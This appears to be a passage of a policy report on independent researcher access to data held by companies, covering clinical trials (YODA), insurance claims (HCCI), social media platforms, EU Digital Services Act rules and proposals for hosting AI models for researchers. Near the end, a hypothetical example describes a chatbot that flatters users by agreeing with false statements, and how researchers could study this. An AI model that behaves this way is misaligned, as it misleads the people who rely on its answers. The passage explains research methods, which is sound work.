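Under this pressure, Medtronic paid Yale University $2.5 million to set up the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Independent reviews find less benefit, more harm than first reported* (2013). In 2011, YODA began its first project, which was to commission two separate analyses of all Medtronic's trials of rhBMP-2, published and unpublished.

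Medtronic handed over records on individual patients. A journal article gives averages and whatever complications its authors chose to mention, but with a row of data for each patient, a reviewer can recount the complications and include people the article left out.

Yale chose teams at Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York in England. Medtronic dealt with Yale's project leaders and had no contact with either team. Neither team saw the other's findings before publication. Both reports appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2013.

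The Oregon team analysed 13 trials sponsored by Medtronic and 31 cohort studies, which follow groups of patients without assigning their treatment at random. BioCentury's *Independent reviews of Medtronic's InFuse published* reports that the team found Infuse had no proven clinical advantage over bone from the hip and might cause important harms. Cancer was more common at 24 months among patients who had received Infuse, but the cases were few and of different kinds. The BMJ's *First reviews are published* reports that the York team also found little benefit and possibly more harm. The reviews found substantial evidence that medical journals had published biased reports on the product.

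The two teams had 11 randomised trials in common, according to *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, but one team pooled results across types of operation while the other analysed each type separately. One team also obtained patient records from an additional trial that industry had not sponsored. Since the teams reached much the same verdict using different methods, a quirk of one team's method is unlikely to explain it. Christine Laine, the journal's editor, made a similar point in an accompanying article quoted in Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013). A second team is less useful against a fault in the data, because if a patient's record had been missing from Medtronic's files, both teams would have missed it.

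The Infuse reviews show that a company can pay for an audit and still get damaging findings. They offer less evidence about whether a company would agree to an audit without pressure from reporters and senators.

After the reviews, YODA opened the data to other researchers. It approved all four groups that applied, and two finished their work. It received no requests after January 2014, so Medtronic stopped offering the data in summer 2015. The two completed projects kept their access for five years in case anybody questioned their results, according to Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. Marlow Credit's critics had no such continued access when a referee asked for another test.

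### Who decides on Johnson & Johnson's trials

YODA's next client, the drug and device company Johnson & Johnson (J&J), had a much larger collection of trial data and was not facing a scandal over it. In January 2014 J&J announced that Yale would handle requests for the data. YODA would make the final decision on every request, according to BioCentury's *J&J partners with Yale to vet data requests*. The first data became available that October.

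A researcher submits a proposal that lists the trials she wants and explains how she will analyse them. YODA's reviewers, who cannot see her name or funding, check that the question has scientific merit and that the data could answer it. J&J, also without knowing who she is, checks whether the data are ready to share and whether anyone at the company is already working on a similar project. A similar project is not a reason to refuse the request, and YODA posts J&J's assessment publicly. Yale then signs an agreement with the researcher's institution, and she works on a secure platform from which she can export her results but not the data. She must send YODA a copy of any paper, but J&J has no say in what the paper contains.

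YODA decides who may use the available trials, but J&J has a large influence on which trials are available. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023), a think tank case study based on interviews with both sides, therefore goes too far when it says J&J cannot restrict sharing with researchers for any reason. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 trials that were not on YODA's public list, and 83 of them could not be shared. Of those, 26 were still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier, 25 fell outside the agreed scope, 17 concerned products still awaiting approval, and 11 involved a partner company that had not agreed to share. These exclusions are mostly reasonable, but an auditor may specifically want a drug's first 18 months of data.

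J&J itself also puts the data on the platform, as its chief medical officer explained in Applied Clinical Trials' *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing*. YODA then gives the researcher access. For J&J's trials, YODA controls access to the data but doesn't hold the only working copy, so it is an independent gatekeeper rather than a full neutral host.

Two further terms of the user agreement would matter in an audit. Researchers may not use the data for litigation or commercial purposes, which excludes lawyers searching for grounds to sue but also anyone preparing a case for injured patients. Researchers must also report notable safety findings to J&J, because the law obliges manufacturers to pass these on to regulators. J&J may therefore learn of a problem before the public does, even though it cannot block publication.

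YODA's use has grown steadily. *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (2024), a talk by YODA co-director Joseph Ross, gave figures for April 2024. Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) has a count for the start of 2025, and the Yale School of Public Health's guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, updated in January 2026, has the most recent number of publications.

| | Requests received | Approved | Rejected | Publications |
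|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 12 |
| April 2024 | 385 | 368 | 2 | 119 |
| January 2025 | not given | 431 | not given | 157 |
| January 2026 | not given | not given | not given | 215 |

The rows come from different documents and may use different counting rules. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA*, for instance, gives 433 approved proposals in November 2024, two more than the figure for January 2025. The 215 publications came from 166 projects, and the guide lists over 500 trials.

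By August 2018, researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 approved projects that had received data, because they lacked either the time or the statistical skills to work on the platform. Ross told Clinical Leader that many early users treated the data as an extra project. YODA now checks every year whether anyone is still working on each project.

In 2018 only 24 of the 100 requests for J&J's data gave validation of earlier findings as a purpose. An early Duke Clinical Research Institute study of YODA and two similar platforms, summarised in Applied Clinical Trials, found little use of any kind and few attempts at validation. Ross said in 2024 that replications had supported the original studies, and that nobody had published a spurious safety scare. J&J's trials may be sound. But researchers who choose their own questions mostly want to learn something new about a disease, so a host that waits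 for applications may never receive one that would embarrass the data's owner. At HEI and in the Infuse reviews, by contrast, someone commissioned a check of the contested findings.

Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, tried to measure the wider effect by counting follow-up papers on 294 J&J trials in YODA's collection. They found 1,699. The trials' original investigators had written 69% of these, which leaves about 530 by outsiders, more than three times the number of publications YODA was reporting at the time. YODA cannot take credit for all 530, because either many outsiders got the data by another route or papers that pooled several trials were counted more than once.

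### An insurer leaves the pool

Medical prices in the United States are hard to study because private insurers negotiate them in confidence. In 2011 a new non-profit, the Health Care Cost Institute (HCCI), began to pool insurers' claims, the records of what they paid for each treatment. By early 2019 it had data from four rivals: UnitedHealthcare, Aetna, Humana and Kaiser Permanente. The database covered nearly 50 million people a year. HCCI used NORC's remote enclave, and names and other identifying details were removed before researchers saw the data.

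Researchers used HCCI's data to study insulin costs, trends in hysterectomies and the market power of hospitals, according to the Star Tribune. One influential 2015 study showed that places like Rochester, Minnesota, looked cheap in data from Medicare, the public programme for older people, but not in data on privately insured patients. HCCI's chair told HealthExec that the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Trade Commission and Medicare's actuaries also relied on the data.

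On 30 January 2019, Axios' *UnitedHealthcare stops sharing data with research group* reported that United and HCCI had ended their partnership. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare to stop sharing claims data with HCCI*, United's spokesperson cited privacy and data security, and said many companies were revisiting such partnerships to get ahead of possible risks. The spokesperson also said United would keep working with universities and other researchers, and was looking for new ways to do so.

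This would let United choose its research partners one at a time. The American Hospital Association (2021) later accused United of using data as leverage to get favourable coverage from academics, and said that emails pointed to a similar arrangement with HCCI. Hospitals bargain with United over prices and have a motive to criticise it, so the accusation needs support from a source with less at stake. The reasons United gave do not include any unwelcome finding.

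United's exit was gradual. The Health Care Cost Institute said in *HCCI announces end of data agreement with United Healthcare* that it could approve up to ten more outside projects using United's data by the end of June 2019, in addition to those under a separate foundation programme. New and existing research partners could keep using the combined data until 31 December 2022, which gave them nearly four years, long enough to finish most studies and respond to peer reviewers.

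Long-running studies had a harder problem, because United's departure could look like a change in prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that United paid $800 for a scan, its rivals paid $1,000, and each side accounted for half of the scans in the pool. When United leaves, the average rises 11%, from $900 to $1,000, although no hospital has changed its prices. A researcher could avoid this by dropping United from the earlier years as well, but would lose half of the earlier data. From 2023, nobody could use HCCI's copy to recheck a study that had relied on United's records.

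New applicants fared worse than existing users. HCCI stopped taking applications for its commercial dataset because its agreements with data suppliers had changed, and said it was building a larger dataset for 2020. In November 2019 it announced a multi-year deal with Blue Health Intelligence, which has claims data on more than 190 million Americans, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Care Cost Institute Adds Blue Cross Data* (2019). HCCI had found a new source of data within the year, but it could not restore the old series because one insurer's records do not show another's prices.

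### Does joint funding protect independence?

The cases differ on nearly all of the six questions.

| | HEI reanalysis | YODA and Medtronic | YODA and J&J | HCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy? | The project, in a secure facility | The review teams, then approved researchers | A platform that J&J licenses | HCCI, through NORC's enclave |
| Who admits researchers? | Expert panel and HEI's board | Yale | YODA, from the trials J&J can supply | HCCI, perhaps with the insurers |
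| Who reviews outputs? | HEI's review panel | Journal referees | Researchers export their own results | Unclear |
| Who pays? | Normally the EPA and vehicle industry, half each | Medtronic | J&J | Unclear |
| Who can withdraw the data? | Owners got it back after publication | Medtronic, but finished projects kept access | Probably J&J | Each insurer, with a long notice period in United's case |
| Who controls publication? | HEI, with the owners' comments attached | The review teams | Researchers | Unclear |

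HEI is the usual model for joint funding. The EPA and the vehicle makers each paid half its budget, and because they had opposing interests, a report slanted towards one would have offended the other. Splitting the budget would not have given this protection if both had wanted the same answer. But equal shares also give each funder the power to cripple the institute by leaving.

HEI's funders also did not own the data, an advantage that gets less attention. The vehicle industry could not withdraw the health records after HEI confirmed the mortality findings, and Harvard and the ACS, which supplied the records, could not threaten HEI's regular budget. Marlow Credit could both withdraw its data and threaten its host's budget. For an audit, separating the funders from the data owners probably matters more than having several funders.

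The reanalysis broadly confirmed the original studies, though, so the arrangement was never tested by a result that ruined the data owners' work. The memorandum would have let them do little about such a result beyond adding comments at the back of the report.

HCCI spread the supply of data, rather than the costs, across four insurers. The institute survived when United left because the other three remained, but its dataset was no longer complete. Claims from another insurer, such as Humana, could not replace United's in the way that money from any source can replace a lost grant.

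The case for delegating decisions rests mainly on Infuse. Medtronic let Yale choose the reviewers, Yale kept them apart from the company, and the verdict went against Medtronic, which had paid for the review. J&J's arrangement gives YODA equally clear authority over requests, but YODA had rejected only two by April 2024 and there is no record of an open conflict, so the published figures cannot show how well that authority would withstand one. At HCCI, decisions may not have been fully delegated. HCCI described the ten extra projects as approved by "HCCI and its payer partners", which suggests that the insurers had some part in the choice.

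### When the owner pays

The most obvious objection to YODA is still that the data owner pays for it. Ross discloses that J&J funds the project through a grant to Yale. YODA's own leaders, with J&J employees as co-authors, also produced much of the published evidence on how well it works, including Ross and colleagues' five-year account and Taherifard and colleagues' study of publications. Taherifard and colleagues do state that J&J, as funder, had no role in the research. YODA's leaders may feel the same unspoken pressure as the admissions panel that depended on Marlow's grant.

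YODA's main defence is that it works in public. It posts the proposals it approves, its own reviews and the company's assessments, so an outsider could spot a pattern of refusals. Researchers pay nothing, which helps those without a grant. Medtronic's funding did not win it favourable treatment either. Openness makes crude interference difficult, but it protects much less against quiet influence on the project's scope or on the questions YODA thinks worth promoting, because that influence leaves no rejected requests to count.

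Charging the owner also makes practical sense. Somebody has to remove identifying details and turn old files into a usable form, and the company knows its files best. When one researcher asked for all 123 trials then on the list, YODA estimated that preparing them would take at least six months, which a small university team could hardly pay for.

But an owner that pays for the platform also decides how much capacity to buy. At first, places were limited and users had too little storage. Some lost work when programs closed without warning, and three requests ended because the researchers could not download the data. Ross says a new platform now has room for everyone, though demand for more software and storage continues.

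Dependence on one payer is harder to fix. YODA's current partners are J&J and Kenvue, which was J&J's consumer-health business until 2023. ICPSR could carry on without its largest sponsor, but YODA might struggle to survive without J&J. Vivli, which shares trial data from many organisations, says it had 59 data contributors and 8,711 studies on 1 October 2026. It had approved 1,054 of 2,233 requests, a much lower share than YODA's, though the totals don't show how many of the rest were refused, withdrawn or still pending.

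Ross and colleagues suggested in 2018 that researchers could seek public or charitable grants to cover the cost of using shared data, and that funders of academic trials could include money for data sharing in their grants. They doubted that this would work while research money was so scarce. In his 2024 talk, Ross still listed a sustainable way to pay for data sharing as one of the unsolved problems.

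## Social media data and voluntary sharing, 2018 to 2026

When UnitedHealthcare left the Health Care Cost Institute, researchers could keep using the insurer's records for nearly four years because the institute already had a copy. Academics who negotiated with social media companies in the same period had much less protection against a company's withdrawal, because the company usually kept the underlying data. The academic intermediary chose the researchers or ran the computers they worked on.

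### Social Science One waits for Facebook

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. The next month Facebook announced a partnership called Social Science One with Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. They wanted to let outside academics study Facebook's internal data on its 2.2 billion users, according to Vox's *Why no one really knows how bad Facebook’s vaccine misinformation problem is* (2021). A researcher could learn, for instance, how many people had seen a link and what groups they belonged to.

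Under the plan, Social Science One would choose the research projects and charitable foundations would pay for them. Facebook would prepare the data and keep its internal records.

Facebook was so slow to deliver the data that in August 2019 the foundations funding Social Science One gave it until the end of September, and said they would otherwise start to wind the programme down. Their money went to researchers, not to Facebook, so withdrawing it would have penalised only the researchers, who were still waiting for the data. Keeping funders separate from data owners had protected the audit in the air-pollution reanalysis, but here it left the funders with no leverage over Facebook.

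The main dataset came out in February 2020, 22 months after the launch. BlueSci (2020) reported that it summarised 38 million links that people had shared on Facebook over more than two years. Persily resigned before that year's US elections and began to argue for new laws instead.

### An error nobody in the middle could see

For each link, the dataset gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by users' age, gender, country and political leaning. Researchers knew that it covered only links with at least 100 public shares and could allow for that limit, but they did not know that it left out about half of Facebook's American users.

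Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the problem in 2021 when he compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published on its most popular posts. The two did not match, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that Facebook had included Americans only if they engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings.

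Facebook announced the error on 10 September 2021, 19 months after the release. King estimated that Social Science One had by then shared the data with at least 110 researchers, who had used it in dozens of papers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The data for other countries was unaffected.

Suppose, for example, that an election story and a cake recipe each get a million American views. People with a detectable political leaning account for 800,000 of the story's views and 200,000 of the recipe's. Facebook's table would show the story as four times as popular as the recipe, although both got the same number of views. A researcher might then greatly overestimate how much politics Americans see on Facebook.

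A table that leaves people out can still look complete, because its columns add up and the missing people leave no blank rows. Social Science One could have found the gap only by checking the table against Facebook's user records, which it did not have, or against a count from another source, as Giglietto did. Storing the table on a university server would not have revealed the gap. To find such gaps, a host needs the original records or the right to inspect a sample of them. Krewski's team had both in the air-pollution case, and it started by auditing the original files.

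Facebook blamed a technical error and said it had told affected partners itself and was working quickly on a fix. It also invited at least one team to measure the damage. That team had warned in a research note a few weeks earlier that the 100-share limit could distort basic statistics, and its *Addendum* to the note describes how it accepted Facebook's offer. This was a decent response, but it left researchers dependent on Facebook again. King said nobody could tell how serious the errors were until Facebook supplied corrected data.

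Social Science One's co-chairs and European advisers had warned of this weakness in a joint statement that Boing Boing reproduced. They wrote that all findings depended on trust that the platforms had supplied complete and accurate data, and they called for independent auditors to verify it. Persily signed as co-chair, so the statement dates from before he left in 2020. Giglietto also signed.

Outsiders also had to find the gaps in CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following public posts. A team that included Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at New York University, discovered that posts from around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had disappeared from it, according to NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool*.

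### The Meta Content Library changes hands

In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public material from Facebook and Instagram that later replaced CrowdTangle. Researchers could analyse posts in the library but not export them. Engadget's *Meta’s Content Library provides researchers with digital ‘clean room’ for data access* compared this arrangement to a clean room.

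Researchers can search the library on a website that Meta runs or query it with a program through an application programming interface (API). At first, ICPSR reviewed applications for both, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta’s API Products*. ICPSR's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) also ran the enclave where researchers used the API. Meta promised in *Get access* that access and computing would be free for researchers.

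Meta kept the library, so ICPSR could not check whether posts were missing. But ICPSR decided who got access, ran the machines and checked results before they were released. Within a few months, it lost some of these powers and its price advantage.

In August 2025 SOMAR began asking research teams to choose between its enclave and the Secure Research Environment, a workspace run by Meta. On 8 December all new applications moved to Meta's portal, and France's secure data centre, CASD, now reviews them. SOMAR (2026) announced the move in a newsletter without giving a reason. SOMAR introduced charges on 1 March 2026, according to its enclave guide, two months later than planned.

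| | Until late 2025 | ICPSR's enclave, 2026 | Meta's environment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the library? | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Who reviews applications? | ICPSR | CASD, then Meta | CASD, then Meta |
| Who runs the computers? | ICPSR | ICPSR | Meta |
| Who checks results before export? | ICPSR staff | ICPSR staff | Meta's software, at least at first |
| What does a team pay? | Nothing | $371 a month, plus $1,000 if new | Nothing |

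CASD is best known for hosting confidential French records, which researchers access remotely. For Meta, it reviews applications and does not store or analyse the posts. Its review usually takes two to three weeks, according to Meta's application guide. CASD can ask an applicant for more information twice, and rejects the application if it is still incomplete after that. After CASD's review, Meta takes up to three more weeks to process the application and sends the decision. The guide does not specify what Meta checks at this stage or whether it can refuse an applicant whom CASD has approved.

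The fees may matter more than the change of reviewer. A new team pays $5,452 to use ICPSR's enclave for a year, or $9,904 for the full two years of an approved project. SOMAR says the fees cover computing, storage, security and staff. A doctoral student without a grant will probably choose the free option and work on the computers of the company she is studying.

SOMAR's *FAQ* also compares what researchers could export under the two options in 2025. ICPSR's staff could release tables and summary statistics after their usual output review. Meta's software exported code and charts automatically, without a wait, but did not export tables or summary statistics. Meta planned to add a disclosure review by the end of that year.

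The rules on deleted posts also differ. Every 180 days, researchers using ICPSR's enclave must remove posts that are no longer in the library and certify that they have done so. Meta's system clears saved results and local files from researchers' notebooks on the first of each month. Both systems exempt projects on systemic risks in the EU from these rules. People who delete a post can fairly ask researchers to delete it too, but a sociologist who reruns her code in May may get a different answer than she did in April, and she will no longer have the old files to find out why.

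ICPSR has kept its full role for one important collection, the data from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Researchers still apply for access through SOMAR and work in its enclave.

Many researchers see the library as a step backwards. *Letter from the Editor* (Political Communication Report, 2026) criticises platforms for becoming less willing to supply the data scholars need. An article in the same issue uses the switch from CrowdTangle to the library as its example of clean rooms replacing open interfaces. The main defence of the library is privacy, and SOMAR describes the arrangement with Meta as a responsible way to share data. Privacy justifies some control over deleted posts and searches for individuals, but it is a weaker reason for keeping tables of aggregate results inside the clean room when the posts are public.

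### What European law changes

All these arrangements depended on companies choosing to take part, and each company could leave or change the terms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act removes that choice from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Paragraph 12 gives researchers a right to data that anyone can see on the service, which they request directly from the company. To get internal data under paragraph 4, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator (European Commission, 2025). Internal data could include what individual users saw in their feeds or the results of the company's tests of its algorithms.

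The Commission adopted the detailed rules for internal data, a "delegated act", on 2 July 2025, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025). Most applications go to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in Dublin. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) notes that the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the law covered in September 2025.

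The law firm Matheson sets out the Irish procedure in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*:

1. A researcher applies to the Irish regulator, or to the coordinator in her own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application.
2. The Irish regulator decides whether she meets the legal conditions. They include independence from commercial interests, adequate security, and a project on systemic risks such as harm to elections or to children.
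3. If she does, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The company can ask for changes, and a mediator may try to settle any dispute. A company that thinks she has no right to any data may have to appeal quickly.
5. The researcher gets access on terms that the regulator sets. It can end the access later if she no longer meets the conditions.

In 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and academics, proposed an independent intermediary body to review research proposals and their safeguards. Under the delegated act, the coordinators make the decisions instead, and Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes them as intermediaries between researchers and platforms. Regulators can compel a company to hand over data, which a body of academics could not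 do. But they have less experience with research than academics do, and researchers have had trouble writing applications that satisfy them.

One team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team had failed five of the seven conditions. Its failings included giving too little detail about its commercial independence and not sufficiently proving that it could keep the data secure. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot where the procedure was discussed at length. A regulator should insist on evidence of independence and security, but applicants probably need clearer instructions if a team this prepared fails most of the conditions. The regulator published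 guidance in the same month as the refusal.

Researchers had submitted 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained any, though he thought the process was improving. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said at a conference in September that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to notes on her talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). By comparison, the French committee that rules on access to confidential government records handles nearly 750 requests a year, though it has had much longer to settle its procedures.

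Weller also listed obstacles that would remain even if the regulators worked faster. A researcher who wants to compare three platforms must submit three applications. She must meet international security standards and show that she cannot get the data any other way. She also has to ask for internal data without knowing exactly what the company has. The law requires companies to publish catalogues to help with this, but Weller called the catalogues superficial.

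In *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot attribute much of the difficulty to mismatched incentives and the large gap in resources between platforms and universities. They want simpler procedures and funding for independent research infrastructure. The law requires companies to supply data, but a small university may still struggle to build a facility secure enough to receive it.

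### Fines, refusals and unverified data

Public data has been easier to get, though approval rates vary widely by platform. According to later conference notes by Bruns, X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker in which X had given no applicant direct access. The tracker relies on voluntary reports from researchers, so it may miss some successes.

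In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it had made public data too hard for researchers to get. The decision rejected several of X's reasons for refusing them access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that a company may not exclude researchers from public data merely because they lack a university post. Researchers also do not have to live in the EU.

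In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to offer free access and screen applications faster. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Samuel argues that the only real test is for researchers to apply and see what happens. This seems right, because X has promised outcomes without explaining how its new screening will work.

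Platforms have responded to demands for access by saying that their data are sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The Cambridge Analytica case shows that this worry has a basis. Weller answered that the same companies regularly sell such data. That weakens their case for refusing access, but safeguards are still needed because a leak by either researchers or customers could harm the people in the data.

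Researchers whose applications succeed would still be exposed to an error like Facebook's. At a CASD event in Paris in November 2026, Victor Alamercery, the Commission official who had reported on the 49 applications, acknowledged that the platforms still produce the data that researchers use to study them. Researchers will therefore have to compare it with other sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. He suggested advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. The Commission's own database has more than 45 billion decisions by platforms to remove or restrict content. Giglietto made such a comparison in 2021, and it worked because Facebook happened to have published a figure that contradicted its own dataset.

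On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act because it can search the web, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extra duties for large services apply to it from January 2027, under the Irish regulator. Researchers could then ask for internal data on risks to its users, but they would have to use the same procedure that had produced no approvals by September 2026.

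### SafeInsights sends code to the data

A US project called SafeInsights avoids moving the data. It is building a hub for research on digital learning platforms, such as websites that set maths problems for schoolchildren. These platforms have detailed records of how children learn, but removing everything that could identify a child takes so long that public datasets are often years out of date.

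A researcher using SafeInsights will write her analysis as a program, test it on made-up example data and submit it, without ever seeing the real records. The learning platform will review the program, run it on its own records inside a secure environment, and check the combined results before she receives them. The Luxembourg Income Study works similarly, except that its centre holds the data instead of the organisation under study.

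*A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents the kind of analysis that SafeInsights could run. It compares four models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next problem correctly, using 390,509 answers from 4,743 pupils on ASSISTments, a maths platform. On a pupil's first attempt at a skill, the two newer models scored about 0.63 and the two older ones about 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. By the eighth attempt, the newer models scored 0.76 and the older ones 0.74. This matched an earlier study on older data.

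The infrastructure was still under development, so Zhang and colleagues ran their code on a public dataset outside any enclave. Their study shows that a researcher can write such an analysis in advance and get back only averages. It does not test whether a platform would review the code quickly or fairly.

It also shows how much researchers who cannot see the records must rely on the platform to explain them. In the older ASSISTments data, pupils usually moved on after three correct answers in a row. In the newer data, teachers could set other rules, so some pupils practised for longer. A researcher who didn't know about this change to the website could mistake its effects for a change in how children learn.

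The hub can be independent of the platforms, but each platform keeps its own data and reviews both the researcher's code and the results. This is unlikely to cause trouble when a study compares prediction models. But a researcher might want to know whether children who use a company's paid lessons learn any more than those who don't. The company would learn her question by reading her code, and would see the result before she did. Zhang and colleagues describe no appeal to SafeInsights if a platform refuses. The hub could at least publish every refusal with the platform's reasons, much as YODA publishes Johnson & Johnson's comments, so that outsiders could see which questions a company would not allow researchers to study.

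## Proposals for a public host of AI models, 2022 to 2026

Academics who study AI models have the same problem as those who study social media, which is that the company under study usually runs the system. Since about 2020, many developers have kept the weights of their best models private and sold access through an API, which customers' programs can query. OpenAI announced such a service for its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, and within two years academics had used it for dozens of papers, on whatever terms OpenAI set.

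In 2022 Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, proposed that a public body should offer academics this kind of access. The US government was then planning the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing power and data that few universities could afford. The GovAI paper, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, argued that the NAIRR should give them models as well.

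### The 2022 proposal

NAIRR would build one interface to many models. It would run some of the models on its own machines and forward researchers' requests for the others to the developers hosting them. Researchers could spend their NAIRR computing credits on either kind. They could fine-tune the models, compare their answers and study how they work internally. NAIRR would invite companies, universities and government agencies to contribute.

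Under the proposal, NAIRR could either host a model itself or pass requests on to the developer. As host, it could keep the model running after the developer had lost interest, and the developer would not automatically see the experiments. If NAIRR only passed requests on, the developer could watch each experiment and stop it. Anderljung and colleagues expected that developers would often prefer to host their own models because they would keep more control.

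They argued for outside audits because a large model's workings can be hard to understand and its developer may not reveal what it knows about them. They thought academics were well suited to auditing, since many are more interested in understanding a system than in building an impressive one.

It would also be cheap. As an example, they took a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, which had probably used up to 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and received answers of similar length. Those 400,000 tokens cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand, which they rounded up to $100 to be safe. At that rate, giving each of the roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI in the United States enough credit for five such studies would cost about $9.5 million, about as much as it had cost to train Gopher, a large model that DeepMind built in 2021.

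This estimate uses the price OpenAI charged its customers, so it applies to a model hosted by its developer. A copy hosted by NAIRR would need its own machines. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-hosting to be cheaper still, but the savings depend on researchers keeping the machines busy.

The interface was also meant to address misuse, such as disinformation campaigns. Its operator can block some requests, watch for suspicious activity and tighten the rules when somebody finds a loophole. Researchers would get access to most models easily but would have to apply separately for those with a high potential for misuse, and NAIRR could limit how they queried or modified these models.

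They suggested, for example, that NAIRR should watch for users who generate large amounts of political content. A propagandist would do that, but so would a researcher measuring how well a model writes propaganda. To tell them apart, NAIRR would have to know about the researcher's study beforehand, so it would need something like the project applications that data archives use.

### What the Task Force adopted

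GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* made the same recommendations to the NAIRR Task Force, the 12 experts designing the programme at Congress's request. It added that anyone who wanted a large amount of computing power should face extra review, because people might use NAIRR to build dangerous models.

The NAIRR Task Force's final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. An independent organisation would run NAIRR day to day, and partner institutions would supply the machines. Researchers would apply for credits. Staff would answer small requests, worth about $1,000 of computing time, within two weeks, and expert panels would consider larger ones every quarter.

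The plan's main list of what NAIRR should provide covers computing, data, testbeds, software and user support, but not hosted models. Under the rules on credits, researchers download models as files from a repository free of charge. Under the plans for a data commons, users share models and improve them together. A company that wants to keep its weights secret could not contribute in either way. Contributors to the commons might earn public recognition or preferential access to NAIRR's resources, which would appeal more to a university laboratory than to a company with its own data centres.

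The Task Force also leaned towards open release. It wanted the organisations running NAIRR to make products developed with federal money open source, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data. That list of exceptions did not include models that people could misuse, although the risk of misuse had been one of GovAI's main reasons for wanting an interface. Larger requests for computing power would get closer scrutiny, as GovAI had asked, but reviewers would look mainly at the research plan, funding and computing needs. Those criteria are sensible for rationing scarce machines, but reviewers using them might still miss a dangerous project. A separate ethics board was to advise on privacy and civil rights.

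The Task Force adopted the Five Safes for sensitive material and proposed a separate zone of research enclaves, called NAIRR-Secure, for health records and confidential government data. The zone could in principle also hold a company's model weights, if the company were willing to put them there.

### What researchers need to do with a model

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager looked at what an interface for researchers would have to offer. They reviewed published studies, interviewed 12 AI researchers, and sorted the ways of working with a model into five groups.

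Suppose that a researcher suspects a chatbot of agreeing with its users even when they are wrong. She could use all five:

- Sampling: she sends the chatbot 10,000 false statements and counts how often it agrees. If she can also see the probability of each possible next word, she learns how close it came to disagreeing.
- Fine-tuning: she trains it further on a few hundred polite corrections and checks whether it stops flattering people, including on subjects her examples did not cover.
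- Inspecting: she records the activations when the model agrees with a falsehood and compares them with those when it corrects one.
- Modifying: she changes some of these activations while the model is working. If it then starts to correct the user, she has probably found part of the cause.
- Extra information: she compares versions of the model from before and after the developer trained it to please users, or searches the training data for flattery.

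Most evaluations of what models can do needed only sampling, preferably with some fine-tuning. Studies of how models work internally needed nearly full access. The studies of alignment, the attempt to make models behave as people intend, all used private or openly released models rather than an API.

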